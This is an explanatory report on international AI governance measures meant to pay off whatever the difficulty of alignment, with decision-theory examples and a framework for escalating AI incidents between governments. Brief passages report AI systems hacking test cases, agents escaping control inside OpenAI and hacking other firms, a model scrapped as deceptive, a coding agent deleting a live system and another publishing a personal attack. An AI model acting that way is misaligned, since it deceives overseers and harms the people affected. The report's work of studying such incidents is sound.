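# International AI Measures Worth Adopting Whether Alignment Is Easy or Hard

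## What alignment difficulty means and why it divides views on international rules

Alignment is the task of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody knows how hard this will be for systems far more capable than today's, and people who make different guesses want different things from international agreements. Those who expect it to be easy worry mostly about who gets powerful AI and what they do with it, while those who expect it to be close to impossible want governments to keep everyone from building such systems. Supporters of a few cooperative measures, such as hotlines between governments and a count of the world's AI chips, say these are worth having whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard.

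In one small failure of alignment, a programmer asks a model for code that passes a set of tests, and the model rigs the tests. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet "loves hacking test cases".

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, and it can happen even when the system is well aligned. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a search in which researchers found 40,000 potential toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Anyone who ran the same search to build a weapon would be misusing a system that followed its instructions correctly.

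Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to an anniversary post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for a worse situation, in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

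### Two ways of grading the difficulty

A chess comparison in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the difficulty of alignment is hard to judge in advance. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice is unlikely to spot a grandmaster's. Researchers learned most of what they know about alignment from models whose work people could still check.

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic one, the training methods of 2023 are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a plausible outcome, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic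 world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, a possibility that matters a great deal for diplomacy.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the same range more finely. Each level is defined by the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy or the balance of security.

| Level | What would be enough |
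|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, which yields commonsense behaviour by default |
| 2 | Human feedback: people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback from AI systems fills the gaps in human feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they could not check alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with AI systems also doing research on how to improve it |
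| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the model for signs of deception |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous models, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out beforehand, because experiments are unsafe or come too late |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind current systems |
| 10 | Nothing |

Two assumptions divide the scale into three ranges. From level 4 up, Martin assumes that a system clever enough to earn perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to produce what they like rather than do what they want. From level 8 up, the scale assumes what the researcher Nate Soares calls a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities jump so suddenly that earlier alignment methods stop working. Current techniques therefore suffice at levels 1 to 3, and experimental ones at levels 4 to 7. From level 8 up, alignment needs a fundamentally new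 approach or is impossible.

The ordering is Martin's own attempt, and the steps between levels are not equal in size (Martin guessed that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are big). Alignment difficulty is the effort it takes to guide an AI system's behaviour "well enough", and people disagree about what counts as well enough. Some want a method that works however intelligent the system becomes. Others would accept one that can align a system good enough to take over alignment research, and let that system do the rest. So two researchers could agree about every experiment so far and still choose different levels of difficulty.

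### Where expert opinion stands in late 2026

Some researchers became more optimistic about alignment in the winter of 2025–26. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December, convinced that current strategies will be enough. In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported both and explained the optimists' reasoning. They argue that models trained on huge amounts of human writing absorb a working grasp of human values, and that because models improve gradually, developers can fail many times and learn from it. Leike also judged in January that alignment is unsolved but increasingly looks solvable.

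Even the optimistic assessments included a major reservation. Leike told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) explains. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) took the middle position that alignment improves as models become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes.

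The news about alignment got worse later in the year. In an August debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is more or less out of reach for today's institutions. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's transcript (2026). In October, OpenAI scrapped the model it had meant to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information reported this in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, whose headline gives the view of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Less than a year earlier, Russell had thought safe AI possible, given regulation. In November, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, gave no single current approach better than even odds of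 letting people control superintelligence. The hope expressed in Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Christiano (2026) is that AI systems will work out the answer themselves, which is roughly a bet on level 5 of Martin's scale.

Surveys do little to settle how hard alignment is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites, for comparison, a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median answer was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. Those figures are now old, and they combine how hard alignment is with how hard people will try to achieve it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. In a newer exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*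 (2026), 272 experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Some called AI pursuing its own goals unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", and others found it implausible with current architectures.

### How the preferred strategy shifts

A year later, Martin returned to the scale in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), a paper associated with the research group Convergence Analysis. It assesses which of three strategies looks best at each level of difficulty and for each guess about timelines, meaning how soon transformative AI will arrive.

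Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules give trustworthy developers a lead, which they use to spread aligned systems that defend against dangerous ones. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States, alone or with allies, takes over its AI companies in law or in practice and races to a dominant position. A Global Moratorium slows or pauses development above some level of capability, through international control of large training runs and computing power, to allow time for research and defences.

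| Difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger institutions; Strategic Advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

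If alignment is easy, whoever builds transformative AI first can control it, so it matters enormously who that is. If alignment is very hard, nobody can control it, and the contest becomes what has been called a "suicide race", in which it doesn't matter who wins. Long timelines make both concerns less pressing, because they leave decades for research and ordinary regulation.

The original heat map shows its authors' beliefs rather than data, as they acknowledge. They assume that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that the reader starts out roughly indifferent between them, which they concede is unrealistic. More seriously, each cell's recommendation applies to a government that knows which cell it is in, and no government does. Given this uncertainty, a moderate chance of being at level 9 could justify a moratorium, since extinction is so much worse than delay. But a half-enforced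 moratorium might slow only the most careful developers and let the others take the lead, which could end just as badly. The heat map cannot show which argument is stronger.

Martin and colleagues rank the moratorium as the least likely of the three to be enacted, so the remedy becomes less attainable as alignment gets harder. They also rule out Cooperative Development on very short timelines because the incentives to race or defect are too strong. Such timelines make cooperative measures harder in general, and a fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from matching people to far surpassing them, would add to the difficulty.

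### Why binding limits are hard to agree on

A binding limit is an enforceable international cap, halt or condition on developing advanced AI. Suppose two governments both expect transformative AI in ten years, but one thinks alignment is easy and wants regulated development, while the other thinks it is very hard and wants a halt. They can't easily compromise, because each thinks the other's preferred treaty would do real harm. Martin made the general point in 2023 that strategies that are necessary if alignment is easy can, at the extreme, cause an existential catastrophe if it is hard.

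People at the two ends of the range start from very different expectations. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and they want an aggressive policy response. No economic benefit could outweigh extinction. For someone who shares Garriga-Alonso's view, a halt would give up the benefits of AI to prevent an unlikely disaster.

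*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a collective action problem in which developers who fear catastrophe keep racing because stopping alone would lose them their place without reducing the danger. A limit therefore has to bind nearly everyone who could build such a system, including those who think alignment is easy. Waiting for evidence to persuade them may not work, given Anthropic's warning that a world where alignment is very hard can look fine until very late.

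Two governments that disagree about how hard alignment is could in principle still agree on limits, because they both fear misuse. Misuse of an aligned system is equally dangerous whether alignment is easy or hard, and Martin and colleagues favour slowing down on short timelines partly for that reason. But the governments would then have to agree about timelines, which are about as disputed as the difficulty of alignment.

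### Five measures that do not wait for an answer

This is why measures that would make sense at every level of alignment difficulty are attractive. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three possible international regimes for AI: non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible, but that a variety of policies would be valuable under all three. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise finds that some policy goals depend more than others on the choice of strategy. For instance, widening America's lead over China looks less valuable to anyone trying to preserve an international balance of power.

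However, a measure that helps under three regimes may not help at all ten levels of difficulty. A stricter standard is that the measure be no-regret, leaving its adopters no worse off at any level than if they had done nothing, or at least low-regret, burdening them little where it proves unnecessary. Five measures might meet this standard.

Incident notification means governments tell one another about serious AI accidents and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. In the OpenAI case, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents were breaking loose in May, and the company gave no real public explanation until the end of July.

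Crisis hotlines are permanent lines of communication between rival governments. If AI agents attack a foreign network and nobody ordered it, officials need a fast way to tell the other government before it treats the attack as deliberate.

Shared evaluation science would give countries common methods for testing what AI systems can do and tend to do. Anthropic saw a use for better safety measurement in all three of its scenarios. It shows that systems are safe in the optimistic scenario, helps keep the risk low in the intermediate one, and lets researchers prove the danger to others in the pessimistic one.

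Verification research looks for ways to check that a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. A moratorium would need such checks from its first day, so the research has to start before any treaty exists.

Compute tracking means knowing where the chips for advanced AI are and who is using them at large scale. A government that fears misuse wants this information to see who could train a dangerous model, and one that fears loss of control would need it to enforce a halt.

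## How to test whether a measure pays off at every difficulty level

Whoever calls a measure no-regret is making a claim about every level of alignment difficulty at once, including the levels they think unlikely. Checking the claim takes four steps:

1. List the difficulty levels. Martin's ten would do, and so would three broad ones.
2. Estimate what the measure would bring and what it would cost at each level, supposing that level to be the true one.
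3. At each level, compare the result with what would happen if governments did nothing.
4. Compare it again with what would happen if they did more, for instance by agreeing on a binding limit.

Stopping after step 3 leaves open whether a measure is enough, even though a measure that gets that far already looks safe to adopt.

The list in step 1 should contain only things that the measure cannot change. Otherwise, a measure could look better in every case on the list and still be a mistake because it made the worst case more likely. Alignment difficulty mostly qualifies, since a hotline between two governments, for example, doesn't make AI systems easier to align. Political will doesn't qualify, because these measures are partly meant to build it.

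### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for the world as a whole. "Foundations only" means the five measures without any cap on AI development.

| Option | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 90 | 50 | 5 |
| Foundations only | 92 | 60 | 10 |
| Binding limit now | 70 | 65 | 40 |

If alignment is easy, AI does a lot of good almost regardless of what governments do, and a limit mainly delays the benefits. If alignment is hard, hotlines and shared tests help a little, but only a limit does much to prevent disaster.

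Foundations do better than no cooperation at every level, by 2, 10 and 5 points. Decision theorists call this dominance. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) defines one act as dominating another if it is certain to turn out at least as well. The idea rests on what he called the sure-thing principle. For example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought hardly any other principle of decision was as widely acceptable, but added that it settles a decision "all too seldom".

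Dominance doesn't depend on how likely each difficulty level is, so, as Savage pointed out, two people with very different probabilities will agree about it if they agree on which events have no chance of happening. This makes no-regret measures especially attractive in a field where one expert puts the chance of hard alignment at a few per cent and another thinks it nearly certain. With the payoffs above, both experts should reject doing nothing.

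They would still have to choose between foundations and a binding limit, because neither dominates the other. The limit does better than foundations if alignment is moderate or hard, but much worse if it is easy.

### Regret against the best choice

An option's regret at a given difficulty level is the best result available at that level minus the option's own result. For example, if alignment is hard, the best option yields 40 and foundations yield 10, so choosing foundations has a regret of 30.

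| Option | Easy | Moderate | Hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Foundations only | 0 | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Binding limit now | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 |

The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) developed it from Abraham Wald's work. Here the rule favours the binding limit, whose largest regret is 22. Foundations come second at 30, not far ahead of doing nothing.

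So the same package is "no-regret" in the everyday sense, which compares it with inaction, but has a large regret in the technical sense, which compares it with the best thing governments could have done. Someone who hears only the "no-regret" label could easily conclude that foundations are sufficient, which doesn't follow.

Small changes to the invented numbers reverse the result, so it doesn't show that governments should adopt a binding limit either. If the limit yielded 60 rather than 70 under easy alignment, its largest regret would be 32 and the rule would favour foundations. The rule would also favour foundations, with a largest regret of just 5, if governments enforced the limit so badly that it yielded only 15 under hard alignment.

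The rule also has a defect of its own, which Savage credits the statistician Herman Chernoff with raising. Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others the rule recommends. Suppose one country could race for dominance, with payoffs of 110, 40 and 0. The race has a largest regret of 40, so the rule rejects it. But 110 is now the best result under easy alignment, which raises the binding limit's largest regret from 22 to 40 and leaves foundations at 30. The rule therefore switches from the limit to foundations because of an option it rejects. Savage compared this to a shopper who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore takes a duck instead of a chicken. In the preface to the later edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

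An alternative is to weight each level by its probability. With equal weights, the limit averages about 58, foundations 54 and no cooperation 48. If moderate alignment has a one-in-three chance, foundations beat the limit only if the chance of hard alignment is below 25%. Experts' estimates fall on both sides of 25%, so this method brings back the original disagreement. Minimax regret is more useful as a warning, because it shows how much worse an option could turn out than the alternatives, and at which difficulty level.

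### The value of being able to decide later

Foundations might be worth more than 92, 60 and 10 if they help governments make a better decision later. This extra worth, called option value, comes from leaving other choices open until more is known.

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick's *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949) is an early mathematical treatment of a problem in which a decision-maker can, at each stage, either stop and act or gather more information. Wrong actions and further information-gathering both count as losses.

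Savage gives the example of a shopper deciding how many pounds of grapes to buy when the grapes may be poor, fair or excellent. Without tasting any, the shopper does best to buy one pound, which has an expected value of 1 unit. Tasting a few gives an imperfect sign of their quality. The shopper can then buy none if the sign is very bad and three pounds if it is very good, which raises the expected value to about 1.26 units. Tasting is therefore worth up to 0.26 units, and knowing the quality for certain would be worth 1 unit.

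Governments might adopt the foundations first and use them to learn how hard alignment is before deciding whether to impose a limit. Suppose again that the three levels are equally likely, and that governments learn the true level in time and impose a limit only if alignment is hard. On average, this beats an immediate limit as long as the late limit is still worth more than 23 under hard alignment, compared with 40 for an early one. Considerable delay could therefore be worth accepting.

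But that calculation assumes that the evidence arrives in time, which Anthropic's warning puts in doubt. It also assumes that a limit remains possible, which depends on how likely foundations are to lead to binding limits. This second assumption matters because gathering evidence has no value if the results can't change the decision.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

If alignment is easy, the foundations package scores only 2 points more than doing nothing. An omitted downside of 3 points would put it below doing nothing, so it would no longer be no-regret.

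One such drawback is that an incident report detailed enough to be useful may reveal how a company trains its models or where its defences are weak. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that companies within one country publish what is harmless and report the sensitive part to a government office that can keep it secure. Rival governments would need an office they both trust, or else have to share much less.

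The harm from false reassurance is harder to estimate. If two governments agree on a common safety test and a dangerous model passes it, both may relax and end up worse off than if they had stayed suspicious. This harm is greatest when alignment is hard, because a capable system that hides its intentions is most likely to fool the test. In that case, foundations lead inaction by only 5 points.

Political capital matters more at step 4 than at step 3. A government that spends two years negotiating a hotline may have little influence or patience left for negotiating a limit. Winter and Bullock dismiss this sort of worry. They want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on keeping their options open, because they think the stakes would justify it. That is plausible for money but less so for political capital, since, as they note in the same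 essay, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

The payoffs above are totals for the world, but each government cares mostly about its own share. A total gain of 2 could consist of a gain of 5 for one country and a loss of 3 for another, and the second country would be right to refuse. Shared tests might help a lagging country catch up, and a register of chips might show a competitor where it is ahead. Losing ground to a rival in these ways matters most to a government that thinks alignment is easy, because it cares most about who builds transformative AI first. Foundations also have their smallest lead over doing nothing when alignment is easy. Each government therefore needs its own table, and a measure is no-regret for all of them only if it passes step 3 in every table.

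### Agreement between people with opposed forecasts

All these estimates are guesses, and people who disagree about AI will guess differently. A second test is whether people with opposed forecasts support the same measure, each for their own reasons.

Savage described a version of the minimax problem for groups, in which the columns of the payoff table stand for people instead of possible states of the world. Each column shows how one person values the options. If one official were certain that alignment is easy, another that it is moderate, and a third that it is hard, all three would prefer foundations to no cooperation, but they would disagree about the binding limit. The odd effect of adding an option also seems more natural in a group. Savage imagined a banquet committee that is about to settle on chicken, hears that goose is available, and compromises on duck. Negotiators who make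 a more extreme proposal may likewise change which compromise the others accept.

In 2025, two groups of authors with very different forecasts tried something like this test. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and progress then accelerates rapidly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published the same month as "AI 2027", treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society without behaving like a separate species. That July, participants in a two-day workshop, including people from both groups, looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The workshop led to a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November.

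Their long-term forecasts are far apart. The three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Yet they jointly endorsed a fairly long list of policies, which they called "sensible in any possible future world":

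- Developers should disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test models during training and at the end of it.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers, give outside researchers legal cover for safety work, and hire enough technical experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
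- Information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results should flow quickly out of companies, because a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous.

The Asterisk article predicts that AI systems will remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, which is a good reason to take the harm of false reassurance seriously. It also calls for more alignment research and, meanwhile, controls that would work even if alignment fails.

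This agreement is impressive, but it mostly spans different views of how fast AI will develop and change the world. Both groups hold that alignment is unsolved. Nobody involved represented the view that current methods are already sufficient, so the easy end of the difficulty scale went untested. The two groups also disagree about the hardest cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls other than alignment can do much of the work of managing AI. The "AI 2027" group thinks so only for weaker systems, and expects those controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. If that group is right, a measure that both support today may lose its value when it matters most.

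A year later, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their "normal technology" position with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a research organisation called STABL. It placed STABL's outlook on a chart whose axes are how seriously a view takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously it takes the obstacles that slow such change, such as regulation and the habits of organisations. The three want to take both seriously, and they complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its leaders' belief that superintelligence would remove the obstacles.

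Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning models and stopping their spread. If dangerous models will be widely available anyway, at least one of the five measures, knowing where the largest stocks of chips are, is worth less. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

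### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock apply the idea of option value to government. They assume that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable, and that governments need years to become competent at such oversight. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and immediately build what they would need to regulate well. That means hiring experts, testing models, requiring companies to report, protecting whistleblowers and helping AI companies guard against theft.

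The burden on companies can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that one rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later dropped, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. But detailed rules can quickly become outdated. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

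They also answer the objection that a government with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They reply that gathering information and hiring staff are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They leave broader emergency powers off their list because a government might use them to entrench itself.

Most of this is a strong argument at step 3, but Winter and Bullock are less convincing at step 4. They think an international treaty banning frontier AI development would be bad policy and has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. One of their arguments against restricting AI is that research would continue in authoritarian states. That is a serious problem if only democracies observe the limit, but a much smaller one if authoritarian states also accept it and let others check their compliance. They advise people who want stricter rules to support capacity-building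 now and keep campaigning, which is sensible if political capital is plentiful but risky otherwise.

### How much of the agreement is international

Very little of it is. The table compares the five measures with the nearest proposals in the two essays that list specific policies.

| Measure | Nearest domestic proposal | Nearest international proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Companies release information about safety incidents (Asterisk) or report incidents to a government agency (Winter and Bullock) | Close allies share some information about what models can do (Winter and Bullock) |
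| Crisis hotlines | None | None |
| Shared evaluation science | Independent audits and government testing (both essays) | British and American institutes test models together (Winter and Bullock) |
| Verification research | Auditors check that companies follow their own safety plans (Winter and Bullock) | None |
| Compute tracking | Governments follow AI capabilities, though not chips (Asterisk) | None |

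Both essays deal mainly with what companies and national governments should do, so leaving out an international measure is not an objection to it, and their authors might well support a hotline if asked. But this common ground is not evidence that people with opposed forecasts support hotlines, joint verification research or an international count of chips. Even the proposals for sharing across borders involve friendly countries, where leaks and lost advantage are smaller worries.

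RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) comes closer to the international question. It argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people can live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own future, and if a global security architecture keeps competing powers stable enough for anyone to build such a world. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation at Fudan University under the same title, highlighted the paper's claim that the United States and China, though rivals, both want to avoid losing the power to decide their own future.

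Governments share an interest in keeping control of their own futures, and a Chinese university thought this worth presenting to Chinese readers. But the interest is so general that two governments could share it and still disagree about whether a chip register protects or threatens that control.

A policy can suit many futures without being cooperative. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), recommends measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Some would make the AI ecosystem more resilient, but others would develop American capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which Beijing could reasonably count as a loss in its own table. The agreement test for an international measure therefore needs participants from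 rival governments, who have to count the leaked secrets and lost advantages that American researchers can leave out when they argue among themselves.

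## Deciding which AI incidents governments should report to each other

Telling a rival government about an AI accident gives away information, but keeping quiet may allow the same failure to happen elsewhere. Governments therefore need an escalation criterion, a rule agreed in advance that specifies which incidents they must report to each other. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios, but such a channel is of little use until both governments know which incidents to report.

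Some evidence suggests that leaving this vague is dangerous. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a disaster. When they are unsure where the danger point lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Mengesha expects the same of AI companies and governments as long as they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how the others would respond.

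### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts alleged harms and near harms. Another collection, AIAAIC, requires a sudden event that becomes public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared these definitions and concluded that the field lacks a standard one.

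These differences affect whether and how an event is recorded. Suppose an AI agent gets out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it does any damage. The AI Incident Database could list the event as a near harm. The OECD would call it a hazard, its term for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. AIAAIC could list it only if it became public.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents by the provider's safety claims instead of a fixed list of harms. Before releasing a frontier system, the provider would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident. For example, the provider might claim that the system cannot help a programmer without security training find and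 exploit software flaws. If a user got such help, that would be an incident even if no attack followed. Near misses therefore count, as they do in the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research that Ortega used as models.

Ortega's scheme works less well between governments. Each company writes its own claims, so the same event could count as an incident in one country and not in another. The scheme also covers only systems already released to the public, which leaves out accidents during internal testing.

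The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, says in its report on discussions in Athens that experts disagree about whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. A reactive rule is easier to agree on because it is easier to prove that something caused harm than that it could have. But such a rule would exclude near misses, which other governments could learn from without anyone having been harmed.

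### Who detects it

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection asymmetry. For most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost only to AI developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. The people who could judge the harm can't see the event that triggered it.

Public databases don't fill the gap. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, it listed 657 incidents, and four named people had submitted about half of them. Reporting was voluntary and brought no reward, and most of the leading sources were American or European newspapers.

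In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect loss of control from open sources, such as public records and posts. They interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 observable signs. User-shared transcripts of AI systems behaving deceptively are easy to collect and informative, and one British think tank has already used them to document hundreds of incidents. Another useful sign is a system doing far more than its task requires. The experts had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models, though that is harder.

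An agent can cause trouble without escaping. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business had a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that analysts using open sources cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in companies' private logs. When they published in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case on which to test their methods. The break-in at Hugging Face the next month would have been a difficult test, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own tests and outsiders probably had no suspicious purchase of computing power to notice beforehand.

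Open sources may be more useful for encouraging governments to report honestly, because a state has less to gain from hiding an accident that it expects researchers or journalists to discover anyway.

### What triggers a report

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other dangerous industries, and reduced them to eight criteria. An official works through these in order, then escalates the incident to mobilise an international response, issues an alert to pass on information or offer support, or discards the case as needing no international action.

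1. **Was AI a causal factor?** If not, the official discards the case. If the evidence is weak or disputed, the case stays open while investigators look for more.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military or national security uses. The framework recommends no exclusions.
3. **Does the case meet a condition for immediate escalation?** There are three: a system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system.
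4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials add together the harm from incidents with a shared cause if they fall within a set period. This is about 30 days for a technical cause such as the same model, 60 for a similar way of using AI, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **How bad is the harm?** Harm in any recognised category that reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale leads to escalation.
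6. **Is it spreading across borders?** Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions leads to escalation. So does harm still spreading abroad, if stopping it requires foreign help or if it is irreversible. Otherwise, cross-border spread leads to an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?** If so, the case escalates even though the incident itself is contained.
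8. **Was it a serious near miss?** The official sends an alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly affect other developers or countries.

The framework leaves out intent because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours. The International Health Regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving out intent is helpful for AI incidents, where it may take weeks to learn whether an agent attacked a network on somebody's orders.

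Irreversibility has its own measure, D, the fraction of the original state that nobody can recover, from 0 for a full recovery to 1 for none. Officials estimate D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, D is automatically 1 for both kinds of repair. The true value is seldom clear at first, so officials base the decision on the worst case consistent with the evidence, which keeps their options open.

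### How the criteria performed on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five escalated, two drew alerts and three were discards.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Severe attack with a clear AI role |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors | Escalate | Large total harm from many small events |
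| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert | Platform fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence | Escalate | Deaths, and a pattern that crosses borders |
| A coding agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Limited harm to one person |
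| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence ran an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Linked incidents with severe total harm |
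| A Russian network spread propaganda online for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to remove from trained models |

The result for the coding agent, the test's loss-of-control case, is questionable. The agent had researched the programmer by itself and published a personal attack. It didn't meet the condition for immediate escalation, on the grounds that the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it is unclear who had a "confirmed" ability to intervene. Gomez and colleagues themselves ask whether severity of harm is the best main criterion for new kinds of misalignment.

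The ricin case would have been escalated at once if AI had been confirmed to have helped make the poison. No public evidence showed that it had, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. Only the Indian investigators and OpenAI could have checked the suspect's ChatGPT history. The framework's rule is to keep doubtful cases open, which seems to suit this case better than discarding it. Its creators also raise the possibility of a separate "hold for investigation" status.

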